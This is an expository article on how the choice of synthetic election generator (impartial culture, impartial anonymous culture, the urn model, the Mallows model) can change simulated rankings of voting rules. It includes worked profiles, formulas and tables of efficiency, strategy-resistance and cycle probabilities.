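# How the Choice of Synthetic Preference Generator Affects Comparisons of Voting Rules

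## How voting rules are compared on artificial elections

A voting rule takes a group's preferences over several candidates and returns a winner. Dozens of rules exist, and they can return different winners from the same ballots. Social choice theory, the field that studies them, has traditionally compared rules by their logical properties, such as whether a candidate can lose by gaining support. These properties do not show how often a given failure would occur, and they give little guidance on strategic voting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates, every non-dictatorial rule sometimes gives voters a reason to vote insincerely, so it is more useful to compare how often each rule does so.

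Many researchers therefore run the rules on large numbers of elections and tally the results. Real ballots are hard to use for this because they do not show how much each voter likes each candidate, and strategic voters may misreport even the order of their preferences. In an artificial election, the researcher knows the preferences because he or she generated them. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, found 130 conference papers with experiments on ranked ballots, and 62.3 per cent of them used only synthetic preferences.

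### The five steps

A comparison begins with a generator, a procedure that produces artificial profiles. A profile is the full list of voters' preferences in one election. The generator might draw rankings uniformly at random, make noisy copies of one central ranking (the Mallows model), place voters and candidates in a policy space, or build elections from surveys and real ballots. The researcher applies each voting rule to every profile to find a winner, then scores that winner by a criterion, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rule ranking is the order of the rules by average score.

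*In Silico Voting Experiments* (Laslier, 2010) points out that a simulation must also specify how voters behave, since the same preferences can lead to different ballots. Most comparisons assume sincere voting when determining the winner.

In symbols, the score of a rule f is

S(f) = Σ G(P) · c(f, P),

where the sum runs over all possible profiles P, G(P) is the probability that the generator draws P, and c(f, P) is the mark that f earns on P. The rule and the criterion fix the marks, and the generator supplies the weights. A simulation estimates this sum by sampling. With N independent elections the standard error of a score is about √(S(1 − S)/N), which for a score near one half comes to 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 elections and 0.3 points with 30,000.

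Running more elections reduces the sampling error but does not change the weights G(P), so precise results can still depend on the generator. In *A Statistical Investigation of Social Choice Functions*, Slinko and Leung ran 19 rules on 1,000 random profiles and measured how often each pair of rules chose the same winner. Their results changed very little between runs. But when they replaced uniformly random rankings with a society of three political parties and some independents, several rules changed a lot in how often they agreed with others. Plurality and the two-round runoff, which had been similar, became less so, and the runoff now behaved more like instant runoff.

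### The rules

Under plurality, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The Borda rule gives points for every place on the ballot. With three candidates, it gives 2 points for first, 1 for second and 0 for last. Both are positional rules, which award points by place and elect the candidate with the highest total. Instant runoff, which much of the literature calls Hare, removes the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers each of those ballots to its next remaining candidate, and repeats until someone has a majority.

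Under two other rules, voters do not rank the candidates. In approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. In range voting, each voter rates every candidate on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total rating wins.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in one-to-one majority comparisons, and a Condorcet rule elects that candidate whenever there is one. Sometimes there is none, because majority preferences can form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), and Condorcet rules differ in how they resolve such cases. Minimax, for example, elects the candidate whose worst one-to-one defeat is smallest. If the generator rarely produces cycles, the choice among Condorcet rules may hardly matter. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and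 Condorcet Voting*, found a Condorcet winner in more than 99 per cent of their simulated elections, so using minimax rather than another Condorcet rule made no difference to their results.

A small election, profile P, shows how much the results of voting rules can differ. It has 100 voters, of whom 40 rank the candidates ABC (A first, then B, then C), 35 rank them CBA, and 25 rank them BCA.

- Plurality elects A, with 40 first places against 35 for C and 25 for B.
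- Instant runoff removes B, whose 25 ballots pass to C, and C wins by 60 to 40.
- Borda elects B, with 125 points against 95 for C and 80 for A.
- B is also the Condorcet winner, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, so every Condorcet rule elects B.

The rankings in P do not determine the approval winner. If all voters approve only their favourite, the count is the same as under plurality and A wins. If they all approve their top two candidates, B wins with all 100 approvals. Both sets of ballots are sincere in the ordinary sense, so Laslier treats sincere approval voting as underspecified. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) assumes that each voter approves every candidate at or above that voter's own average. This convention seems reasonable, but it adds an assumption to any comparison that includes approval voting.

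### How a generator can reverse the order

We need a criterion to compare two rules on P. One such criterion is Condorcet efficiency, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the rule elects that candidate. On P, Borda elects the Condorcet winner but plurality does not.

In another profile, Q, 51 voters rank ABC and 49 rank BCA. More than half of the voters put A first, so A is the Condorcet winner and plurality elects it. Borda instead elects B, by 149 points to 102, because no voter ranks B last, while 49 rank A last.

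Suppose a generator draws P with probability p and Q otherwise. Borda's Condorcet efficiency is then p and plurality's is 1 − p. Plurality leads by 70 per cent to 30 at p = 0.3, and Borda leads by the same margin at p = 0.7. The order flips at p = 1/2, even though the rules and the criterion stay the same.

Nobody uses a generator with two profiles, but the arithmetic carries over to generators with billions. Rule f finishes ahead of rule g exactly when

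Σ G(P) · [c(f, P) − c(g, P)] > 0.

(For Condorcet efficiency, the sum runs only over profiles with a Condorcet winner.) Profiles on which both rules earn the same mark cancel out, so the comparison depends only on how much weight the generator gives to profiles where only f succeeds and to those where only g succeeds. Whenever both kinds of profile exist, some generator favours f and another favours g. If one rule does at least as well as the other on every profile, no generator can favour the other. For instance, Condorcet rules have a Condorcet efficiency of 100 per cent under any generator by definition, so no simulation is needed to find it.

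In both P and Q, the candidates can be placed on a line from A through B to C so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite on either side. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Borda could therefore beat plurality under one generator but not under another, even if both generators produce only single-peaked preferences. A generator's general type may not be enough to predict how the rules rank, because its parameters can matter too.

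### Three criteria

Condorcet efficiency measures how well a rule respects majority preferences, but not how strongly voters hold them. Utilitarian efficiency, which accounts for that strength, is the share of elections in which a rule elects the candidate with the highest total voter utility, where utility is a number for how much a voter values a candidate. Rankings do not contain these numbers, so the generator has to supply them.

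If every voter in P and Q values their favourite at 1, the middle candidate at 1/2 and the last at 0, total utility is exactly half the Borda score, and B has the highest total in both profiles. Borda's election of B in Q, which counted against it under Condorcet efficiency, now counts in its favour. But if every voter valued the middle candidate at less than about 0.04, A would have the highest total in Q.

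Resistance to strategy is the share of elections in which no group of voters can gain by voting insincerely. Green-Armytage and colleagues find the winner under sincere voting, then check, for each other candidate, whether the voters who prefer that candidate to the winner could elect him or her by changing their ballots. The election counts as resistant if no such group could succeed. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand 2026) uses the complementary figure, the share of profiles in which some group can succeed.

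Plurality fails this test on P because the 25 voters who rank BCA can vote for C and defeat A, whom they like least. Instant runoff also fails, because A's 40 supporters can put B first and keep C from winning. Borda passes. A's supporters can raise A to at most 80 points, and B already has 85 from the other voters. C's 35 supporters can lower B's score only by giving points to A, who then finishes ahead of C.

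On Q, by contrast, A's majority secures the win under plurality and instant runoff, however the others vote. Under Borda, the same 51 voters can make A win by insincerely ranking its main rival, B, below C, a strategy known as burying. A then gets 102 points, C 100 and B 98.

The table gives the results for the generator that draws P with probability p and Q otherwise, with the middle candidate worth 1/2.

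| Rule | Winner in P | Winner in Q | Condorcet efficiency | Utilitarian efficiency | Resistance to strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | A | 1 − p | 0 | 1 − p |
| Instant runoff | C | A | 1 − p | 0 | 1 − p |
| Borda | B | B | p | 1 | p |
| Minimax | B | A | 1 | p | 1 |

Borda beats plurality on utilitarian efficiency at every value of p, but which rule does better on the other two criteria depends on p. A claim that a ranking of rules is sensitive or robust is therefore incomplete unless the criterion is specified.

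The ranking of voting rules also depends on the criterion in less contrived data. Green-Armytage and colleagues built 126,637 three-candidate elections from a long-running German survey in which respondents rate politicians. Plurality was resistant to strategy in 77.5 per cent of them and Borda in 62.3 per cent, but Borda had the higher utilitarian efficiency, at 95.4 per cent compared with 90.3 per cent for plurality. Range voting was necessarily 100 per cent efficient, because the ratings it adds up were also the measure of utility, but it was resistant to strategy in only 18.1 per cent of elections.

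The two measures used by Green-Armytage and colleagues are coarse. Utilitarian efficiency counts an election as a failure whenever another candidate has a higher total utility than the winner, whether the gap is small or large. They also calculated the main alternative, the winner's total utility as a share of the highest available total, but found the results too similar to justify reporting both.

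A more serious limitation of the strategy measure is that it records whether a group could succeed, but not how often real voters would organise to try.

### Scores, order and the top place

Changing the generator can alter the results in three ways, each with different consequences. It may change the rules' scores but not their ranking, change the ranking as well, or change which rule comes first while the others keep roughly their places.

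In the example above, raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts plurality's Condorcet efficiency from 90 to 60 per cent and lifts Borda's from 10 to 40 per cent, but plurality stays ahead. Raising p past 1/2 puts Borda ahead of plurality, but minimax ranks first throughout. Both changes matter to a reader who wants to know how often plurality fails, but not to one who only wants to know which rule has the highest Condorcet efficiency.

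Durand measured how vulnerable voting rules are to strategic groups, using profiles built from Netflix film ratings and from political ballots in the FairVote dataset. The political profiles were much less vulnerable on average, but with five candidates the rules ranked in nearly the same order on both datasets. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), which compares rules for choosing among written statements, reports similar agreement. Borda did best and plurality worst among the standard rules tested, both on synthetic preferences and on real ones from the PrefLib database.

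The order of the rules is less stable when other settings change. In Durand's Netflix profiles, plurality with a runoff between the top two was less vulnerable than minimax with few candidates, but more vulnerable with seven or eight. The comparison therefore depends on the number of candidates as well as the source of the preferences.

Assumptions about ballots can also change which rule looks better for electing moderates. McCune and colleagues used survey answers to place voters on a left–right line, then measured how far each rule's winner stood from the median voter. In four-candidate elections with a polarised Alaskan electorate, complete ballots and full information, the average distance was 0.132 for instant runoff and 0.097 for minimax. The researchers then let some voters abstain, rank only some of the candidates or misjudge where candidates stood. Across the states, the gap between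 the two rules generally shrank, and in some combinations of state, electorate and number of candidates, instant runoff's winners were closer to the median on average than minimax's.

A change in only the top place is harder to find, but Green-Armytage and colleagues report something close to it. Under most of their six generators, instant runoff and a variant that first elects any Condorcet winner were the most resistant to strategy, apart from the rule that picks one ballot at random. When the researchers placed voters and candidates on a single line, the lead went to a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the candidate with the fewest last places. Some lower places changed too, but the scores of all 54 rules still had a correlation of 0.81 with those from the German survey. A high correlation can therefore hide a change in the top place, which matters most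 to someone choosing a rule. This risk is greatest when the leading rules have nearly equal scores. On utilitarian efficiency in the German data, for example, Borda came first among the rules that use only rankings, but minimax was less than a quarter of a percentage point behind.

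## Uniformly random preferences

The simplest generators make every ranking equally likely. With m candidates there are m! possible rankings (6 with three candidates, 120 with five). Impartial culture (IC) draws each voter's ranking uniformly and independently, so every profile is equally likely. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud introduced the model in 1952.

Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein introduced impartial anonymous culture (IAC) in 1978. It ignores which voter holds which ranking and makes every division of the voters among the rankings equally likely. For n voters and m candidates, the number of these divisions is the binomial coefficient C(n + m! − 1, m! − 1), as Eğecioğlu and Giritligil state in *The Impartial, Anonymous, and Neutral Culture Model*.

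Suppose four voters choose between A and B. Of the 16 possible profiles, two are unanimous and six split the voters evenly, so IC gives unanimity a probability of 1/8 and an even split 3/8. IAC counts only the five possible divisions (4–0, 3–1, 2–2, 1–3 and 0–4) and gives each a probability of 1/5, which raises the probability of unanimity to 2/5. Lopsided elections are much more common under IAC.

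### The urn model

IC and IAC are both special cases of the urn model, in which a contagion parameter, α, controls how strongly later voters tend to repeat earlier ones. The urn starts with one copy of each of the m! rankings. Each voter draws a ranking at random, then returns it with α·m! extra copies. As *Map of Elections* (2024) sets out, α = 0 gives IC, α = 1/m! gives IAC, and as α goes to infinity, all the voters end up with the same ranking.

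With three candidates and α = 1/6, each draw adds one extra copy:

1. The urn holds ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. The first voter draws each with probability 1/6. Say the draw is BCA.
2. The urn now holds seven rankings, two of them BCA. The second voter draws BCA with probability 2/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7. Say the draw is ABC.
3. The urn now holds eight rankings. The third voter draws BCA or ABC with probability 2/8 each, and each of the other four with probability 1/8.

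With α = 0, the urn never changes, so each of the six rankings has probability 1/6 on every draw. With α = 1, the first draw adds six copies of the drawn ranking, so the second voter has the same ranking as the first with probability 7/12.

It is less obvious that adding one copy at a time produces IAC. Suppose that after n draws the six rankings have appeared n₁, …, n₆ times. Any particular sequence of draws with those counts has probability

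n₁! · n₂! ⋯ n₆! · 5!/(n + 5)!,

and there are n!/(n₁! · n₂! ⋯ n₆!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives n!·5!/(n + 5)!, in which the counts have cancelled. Every division of the voters is therefore equally likely, as IAC requires.

The meaning of the parameter varies between papers. In *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) and *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021), it is the number of extra copies, so 1 means IAC. In the other convention, α = 1 means very strong contagion. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) calculates that, at this value, 1,000 voters would hold fewer than eight different rankings on average, even with far more than 1,000 possible rankings. If the number of extra copies is fixed, contagion weakens as candidates are added. Ten extra copies correspond to α = 1.67 with three candidates but 0.08 with five.

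For large electorates, IAC is easier to understand as a two-stage process. The generator first picks a population at random, with every set of shares for the six rankings equally likely, and then draws voters independently from that population. Under IC, exactly one sixth of the population always holds each ranking.

### Near-ties

The IC population supports all candidates equally, so their vote totals in an election differ only by chance. With three candidates, each voter puts a given candidate first with probability 1/3, so the standard deviation of that candidate's plurality share is √((1/3)(2/3)/n). For 10,000 voters, this is 0.47 percentage points, or 47 votes, and the winner finishes about 49 votes ahead of the runner-up on average. For a million voters, the standard deviation of the share falls to 0.047 percentage points.

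Under IAC the same standard deviation is about 17.8 points and stays there as the electorate grows, because most of the variation comes from the choice of population.

Under impartial culture (IC), winning margins grow only with the square root of the number of voters, while the number of voters holding each ranking grows in proportion to the electorate, so small groups can decide an election. Pritchard and Wilson use this in *Impartial-culture asymptotics* to show that the smallest coalition that could change the result by voting insincerely is also of order √n, where n is the number of voters. For a million voters, √n is 1,000, or 0.1% of the electorate.

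Their argument depends on the coalition finding members with suitable preferences, which can fail in a small election. They give an example with eight voters in which A leads B by half a point under Borda (scored 1, ½ and 0). Everyone who prefers B to A already ranks B first and A last, so these voters cannot help B further. A voter with the ranking CBA could bring B level with A by moving B to the top, but nobody has that ranking. In a large IC election about a sixth of voters have it, so the shortage almost never arises. Durand notes that for many rules the share of elections open to manipulation approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows, so IC cannot distinguish those rules by their resistance to strategy.

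### How often the rules agree

Near-ties also make the rules pick different winners, because information that one rule uses and another ignores can be enough to change the result of a close election.

In large IC elections with three candidates, plurality and Borda put any given pair of candidates in opposite orders about one time in six. A's plurality lead over B and A's Borda lead over B both average zero, and their correlation is √3/2, or about 0.87. In a large electorate the two leads are approximately jointly normal, so they have opposite signs with probability close to arccos(√3/2)/π = 1/6. If the voters were instead drawn from a fixed population in which A led B under both rules, the probability of this disagreement would approach zero as the electorate grew.

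Gehrlein and Fishburn calculated that all positional rules elect the same candidate with probability 0.5346 in a large three-candidate election under IC. Vincent Merlin and colleagues later added elimination rules and Condorcet rules, and obtained 0.50116. Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski report both figures in *Agreement among Voting Rules under Single-Peaked Preference Distributions*.

The two numbers are close, so most of the disagreement already exists among the positional rules. When those all agree, the other rules agree with them about 94 per cent of the time. The number of points given for second place therefore seems to matter a great deal under IC, though partly because the candidates are so close together.

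Mousseau and colleagues also examine the urn model. Agreement between rules remains high there, but it need not approach certainty as the number of voters increases. The share of voters with each ranking settles at different values in different runs, and for some of these values the rules elect different candidates however many voters there are. For example, plurality and Borda disagree when the shares match those of profile Q in the previous section.

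### Cycles in large electorates

With three candidates and a large electorate, a Condorcet winner exists with probability about 0.912 under IC and 15/16 (0.9375) under IAC. In the remaining elections, the majorities form a cycle.

The IC figure follows from how the three one-to-one contests depend on each other. If a voter prefers A to B, the ranking must be ABC, ACB or CAB, and only the first of these places B above C. Support for A over B therefore makes support for B over C less likely (1/3 instead of 1/2), which works against a cycle. The correlation between the two contests is −1/3, and in the limit of many voters this gives

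P(cycle) = 1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

If the three contests were independent, their eight possible outcomes would be equally likely. Two of the eight are cycles, so the probability of a cycle would be 1/4. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that the probability under IC approaches this value when all three contests are almost exactly tied.

The probability of 0.088 does not shrink as voters are added, because every contest stays close relative to its random variation. By contrast, any generator that draws voters independently from a population with fixed majorities will reproduce those majorities if the sample is large enough. Suppose 51 per cent of a population prefers A to B. In a sample of 10,000, A's expected share is two standard deviations above one half, so B wins about 2 per cent of the time. In a sample of a million, A's expected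 share is 20 standard deviations above one half, and B has practically no chance of winning.

List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, shows that a small departure from IC can greatly change the probability of a cycle in a large electorate. He moves a small probability ε from one ranking to another, for example from CAB to ABC. A and B remain tied in expectation, but each now beats C with an expected share of 1/2 + ε. A cycle would require C to beat one of them, so the probability of a cycle goes to zero as the electorate grows, however small ε is. If ABC, BCA and CAB all gain at the expense of the other three rankings instead, the population itself has a cycle, and the probability of finding one in a sample goes to one. List thinks the first kind of shift is more plausible, since observers rarely find cycles in real votes.

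Durand uses a model of this kind, the Perturbed Culture, which Williamson and Sargent proposed in 1967. Each voter adopts the same reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking uniformly at random. With θ = 0.02, an expected 51 per cent of voters prefer any given candidate to one placed lower in the reference ranking. Durand does not claim that the model is realistic, but its prediction that cycles become rare fits real data better than IC's prediction that they persist.

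Majority cycles become more common as the number of candidates grows. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, simulated elections with 10,000 voters and counted how often the majority results failed to form a consistent ranking. Between three candidates and six, the share rose from 9.2 to 68.6 per cent under IC and from 6.3 to 67.1 per cent under IAC. These figures include cycles among losing candidates, which can occur even when there is a Condorcet winner. The two generators converge because one extra copy of a ranking matters less in an urn with 720 rankings than in one with six. With six candidates, IAC's random populations are therefore close to uniform, and their small departures from uniformity follow nearly the same pattern as IC's sampling noise.

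Robert May and Lisa Sauermann showed that, under IC with a fixed, odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner becomes very unlikely as the number of candidates grows. Pittel (2025) starts from this result in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner for Uniformly Random and Independent Voter Preferences*.

### Whether IC is the worst case

Many authors describe IC as a worst case for cycles. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) proves this for three candidates and voters drawn independently from a fixed population, in the limit as the sample grows without bound. Voters may be indifferent between candidates, but the population's own majority preference must be transitive, counting ties as weak preferences in both directions.

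The proof has two steps. First, the probability of a cycle goes to zero unless all three pairs of candidates are tied in the population, by the same reasoning as in List's example. Second, Tsetlin and colleagues show that among populations where all three pairs are tied, the probability is highest when the six strict rankings are equally common. Voters who are indifferent between all three candidates make no difference, as long as some voters are not.

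The limit matters because, for any fixed number of voters, the paper gives a population that produces far more cycles than IC. Slightly more than half of this population ranks ABC, and the rest splits equally between CAB and BCA. About three quarters then prefer A to B, and about three quarters prefer B to C, while A and C are nearly level. Whenever chance gives C a majority over A, there is a cycle, so making A's advantage over C small enough brings the probability of a cycle as close to 1/2 as one likes. That probability falls to zero only when the sample is large enough to reveal A's advantage. A simulation with 1,001 voters could thus produce several times as many cycles as IC without assuming a cyclic population.

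Some generators lie outside the class. Under IAC, the randomly chosen population almost never has exact ties. Cycles in large samples arise because the population itself has a cycle, which happens with probability 1/16. The maximal culture draws the number of voters with each ranking independently from a uniform distribution. Its probability of a cycle is at least 11/120 (about 0.092), slightly higher than under IC.

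For more than three candidates, Tsetlin and colleagues offer only a conjecture. They argue that a population should have ties everywhere for every possible cycle to have a chance of appearing, and that the problem's symmetry suggests the uniform distribution. They consider a rigorous proof intractable.

Their theorem weakens a common argument for more realistic generators. When Bradford Jones and colleagues let simulated voters be indifferent between some candidates, the probability of a cycle with three candidates and about a million voters fell from 0.088 to 0.056. They took the lower figure as a sign of realism, since cycles are rare in practice. But within the class the theorem covers, every departure from IC lowers the probability, including departures that resemble no real electorate, except for adding voters who are indifferent between all the candidates. A low rate of cycles is therefore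 weak evidence that a generator is realistic.

### Arrow's criteria under IC and IAC

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns methods that combine voters' rankings into a collective ranking. With three or more candidates, no such method can always satisfy a short list of criteria. Pandit and Cutrone measured how often 13 systems violate at least one of three:

- Unanimity: if every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking does too.
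- Transitivity: the collective preferences contain no cycles or similar inconsistencies.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how voters order those two.

They generated 10,000 profiles for each combination of generator, number of voters and number of candidates. To test independence, they took each pair of candidates, kept every voter's preference between the two, and redrew the rest of the rankings 500 times. If any redraw changed the collective order of the pair, they recorded a violation.

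The table gives the percentage of three-candidate elections with at least one violation.

| System | How it orders the candidates | IC, 10 voters | IAC, 10 voters | IC, 10,000 voters | IAC, 10,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | By each one-to-one result | 23.81 | 15.50 | 9.19 | 6.34 |
| Ranked pairs | Locks in majorities, largest first, skipping any that would complete a cycle | 92.98 | 72.34 | 100.00 | 76.31 |
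| Baldwin | Repeatedly removes the lowest Borda score | 94.84 | 74.84 | 100.00 | 83.32 |
| Borda | By total points | 94.84 | 74.84 | 100.00 | 84.63 |
| Coombs | Repeatedly removes the candidate with most last places | 94.84 | 74.84 | 100.00 | 86.60 |
| Dowdall | By points of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 | 99.78 | 92.59 | 100.00 | 97.03 |
| Copeland | By number of one-to-one wins | 100.00 | 98.10 | 100.00 | 99.97 |
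| Plurality, instant runoff, minimax and three others | Various | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

With ten voters, the scores change a lot between generators, but the order of the systems does not. With 10,000 voters, IC gives every system except pairwise majority a score of 100 per cent, while IAC still separates most of them. This is probably because of near-ties. When two candidates are almost level, redrawing the third candidate's position will nearly always reverse them in at least one of 500 attempts.

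The tables contain small reversals, but none is convincing. With 30 voters, Borda has a slightly lower violation rate than Baldwin under IC (99.89 against 99.99 per cent) but a higher one under IAC. Neither rule can violate unanimity or transitivity, so a separate run that tested only independence should have given the same result. In that run, Baldwin had the lower rate under IC too (99.96 against 99.97 per cent).

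Pairwise majority has the fewest violations in every setting, largely because it satisfies unanimity and independence by definition and so can fail only on transitivity. The choice of generator has little to do with this result. With an even number of voters, ties cause additional transitivity failures, since A can tie with B even though A beats C and C beats B. This helps explain why the rule's violation rate is higher with ten voters than with 10,000.

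The gaps between the other systems under IAC are somewhat uncertain. The test detects a violation only if one of the 500 redraws exposes it, so the true violation rates may be higher, particularly in large electorates. An earlier study by Keith Dougherty and Jac Heckelman used a different search algorithm, and its IAC figures for Copeland and Coombs were about 20 percentage points lower. Changing the search method moved some scores about as much as changing from IC to IAC did.

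### IC as a yardstick

Few researchers believe that voters choose rankings at random. Boehmer and colleagues call IC "highly unrealistic", and *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) uses the same words and adds that studies relying on it may not generalise. Even Mousseau and colleagues, who consider IC arguably the most neutral generator, accept that it does not describe real preferences.

The case for IC is that it has no parameters, so a researcher cannot tune it to favour a rule, and anyone can reproduce the distribution from the numbers of voters and candidates alone. It also treats all candidates alike and is simple enough for exact results such as the 0.088 above. Before *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) analysed ties under more general models, mathematicians knew little about how likely ties were in large elections, except for a few positional rules under IC.

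IC can also be defended as a useful worst case, even if it is unrealistic. If a problem is rare under the worst conditions, it should be rarer still in practice. This reasoning holds for cycles within the limits of Tsetlin and colleagues' theorem, but not for every measure. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025), which examines rules for electing committees, found low rates of axiom violations under IC and IAC and higher rates under more structured preferences. Treating IC as the worst case would therefore underestimate how often these rules violate axioms. When all candidates have similar support, almost any committee is a reasonable choice, so a rule is less likely to choose a bad one.

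The claim to neutrality is also weak because a uniform distribution depends on which elections count as the same. Eğecioğlu and Giritligil propose a third version that ignores the names of the candidates as well as those of the voters. With four voters and two candidates, it leaves three kinds of election (4–0, 3–1 and 2–2), so the probability of unanimity is 1/3, compared with 1/8 under IC and 2/5 under IAC. They argue that sampling ordinary profiles can create a bias for or against particular rules, since some structures appear more often than others. None of the three versions has a parameter to adjust, but the choice between them can change a rule's score.

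One remedy is to repeat an IC experiment under other generators. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* did this for positive involvement, which a rule violates when adding voters who rank a winning candidate first makes that candidate lose. The main patterns found under IC also appeared under a Mallows model, an urn model that adds ten extra copies of each ranking drawn, and IAC.

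## The Mallows model

In the Mallows model, unlike in impartial culture (IC), voters share a central ranking, and each voter's own ranking departs from it at random. The statistician Colin Mallows published the model in 1957. Boehmer and colleagues found that 28.5 per cent of the conference papers they surveyed used it, a larger share than for any other generator except IC.

The swap distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they put in opposite orders. ABC and BAC are at distance 1, because they disagree only about A and B, while ABC and CBA disagree about all three pairs and are at distance 3. Under the Mallows model, a voter holds the ranking r with probability

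P(r) = φ^d(r) / Z,

where d(r) is the swap distance between r and the central ranking, φ is a dispersion parameter between 0 and 1, and Z is the sum of φ^d over all rankings. At φ = 0 every voter holds the central ranking, and at φ = 1 the model is IC. A few papers use e^(−φ·d) instead, in which case a larger φ means less noise.

If the central ranking is ABC and φ = 0.5, a voter holds ABC with probability 8/21, ACB or BAC with 4/21 each, BCA or CAB with 2/21 each, and CBA with 1/21. To draw a vote, a program doesn't need to list all the rankings. It inserts the candidates one at a time, in their central order:

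1. A goes in first.
2. B goes below A with probability 2/3 and above A with probability 1/3.
3. C goes last with probability 4/7, in the middle with 2/7 and at the top with 1/7.

Moving a new candidate above one already ranked adds one swap and multiplies the probability by φ. For instance, the vote CBA has probability 1/3 · 1/7 = 1/21.

### The same φ at different sizes

A value of φ is hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidates, m. The expected swap distance from the central ranking is

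mφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i),

where i runs from 1 to m. For uniformly random rankings it is m(m − 1)/4, half the number of pairs. At φ = 0.5 the expected distance is about 0.90 out of 1.5 with three candidates, but about 7.3 out of 22.5 with ten. The table gives it as a percentage of the uniform value.

| Candidates | Expected distance, uniform rankings | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 60% | 86% |
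| 10 | 22.5 | 32% | 71% |
| 20 | 95 | 18% | 53% |
| 100 | 2,475 | 4% | 15% |

The percentages fall because the expected distance grows at most in proportion to m, while the number of pairs grows with m². The insertion procedure adds an eleventh candidate at the bottom of the central ranking without changing the order of the first ten. Most of the new pairs therefore match this candidate with one ranked much higher, and voters rarely reverse such pairs, so they add little to the expected distance.

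Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, recommend a normalised parameter, norm-φ, which is the percentage in the table written as a fraction. The researcher chooses norm-φ, and the program searches for the φ that produces it. With ten candidates, φ must be about 0.73 to give the same 60 per cent as in the three-candidate case.

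Their evidence comes from weekly rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify charts and stages of the Tour de France. In all three, a measure of how much the rankings differ stayed roughly constant as the number of alternatives grew, as it does when norm-φ is fixed. The Spotify data would give an estimated φ of about 0.6 with 50 songs and 0.8 with 160, though nothing suggests the listeners had changed. None of these data are political, and most of these profiles have far more alternatives than an election has candidates.

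Normalising does not hold everything constant either. At φ = 0.5, the top candidate in the central ranking gets 57 per cent of first places with three candidates and 50 per cent with ten. If norm-φ is fixed instead, that share falls from 57 to 28 per cent, which matters a great deal for plurality. Which parameter to fix depends on what the additional candidates are like. The original model adds ever weaker candidates, while the normalised model adds candidates of roughly random quality. Boehmer and colleagues accept that the original may suit some cases, such as published lists of the best smartphones. It may also suit elections in which the extra candidates are mostly fringe.

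Their warning applies to any study that fixes φ and varies the number of candidates. Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, simulated elections with ten voters, one of them strategic, and up to 100 candidates. At φ = 0.8, Borda was the best rule for the least satisfied voter when there were fewer than 25 candidates. Approval of each voter's top quarter was best between 25 and 65 candidates, and a rule with extra weight on the top places was best above 65. As the number of candidates rises from 25 to 65, the expected distance also falls from 46 to 22 per cent of the uniform value. The best rule may therefore have changed because there were more candidates or because the voters agreed more, and repeating the experiment with norm-φ fixed would help to separate the two effects.

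Drawing φ uniformly between 0 and 1 causes a related problem. With 100 candidates, the expected distance is at most 15 per cent of its value for uniformly random votes for every φ up to 0.8, so voters nearly agree in four fifths of the elections.

### Votes as noisy observations

The central ranking can be read as the truth about the candidates, and the votes as mistaken reports of it. The Marquis de Condorcet took this view in the eighteenth century. In his model, each voter compares every pair of candidates, gets each comparison right with probability p > 1/2, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. This is the Mallows model with φ = (1 − p)/p, so φ = 0.5 corresponds to p = 2/3.

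On this reading, the obvious voting rule is to choose the maximum-likelihood estimate, the outcome that makes the observed votes most probable. Since voters are independent, the probability of a profile is proportional to φ raised to the total swap distance between the votes and the central ranking. The most likely central ranking is therefore the one with the smallest total distance, which is the ranking the Kemeny rule chooses. Condorcet had solved only the cases of two and three candidates, and Peyton Young gave the general solution two centuries later.

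For example, profile Q from the first section has 51 voters ranking ABC and 49 ranking BCA. The total distance to the votes is 98 for ABC, 100 for BAC, 102 for BCA and at least 198 for the other three rankings, so Kemeny returns ABC.

Finding the candidate most likely to be best is a different problem, because it requires adding up the likelihoods of all the rankings that put each candidate first. If every central ranking is equally probable beforehand, these sums are proportional to φ^98 + φ^198 for A and φ^100 + φ^102 for B. The Condorcet winner, A, is therefore the better guess when φ is below about 0.79, but with more noise than that the Borda winner, B, is better.

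The same calculation gives a general result at the two extremes of φ. As φ approaches 0, the ranking with the smallest total distance dominates the sum, so the best guess is the candidate whom Kemeny puts first. As φ approaches 1, φ^D is close to 1 − (1 − φ)D, so the best guess is the candidate with the smallest total distance D, averaged over all rankings that put that candidate first. That average falls by one for each extra Borda point, so this candidate is the Borda winner. Young also studied these extremes, but *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* says that he worked from an example and that his analysis appears to be flawed.

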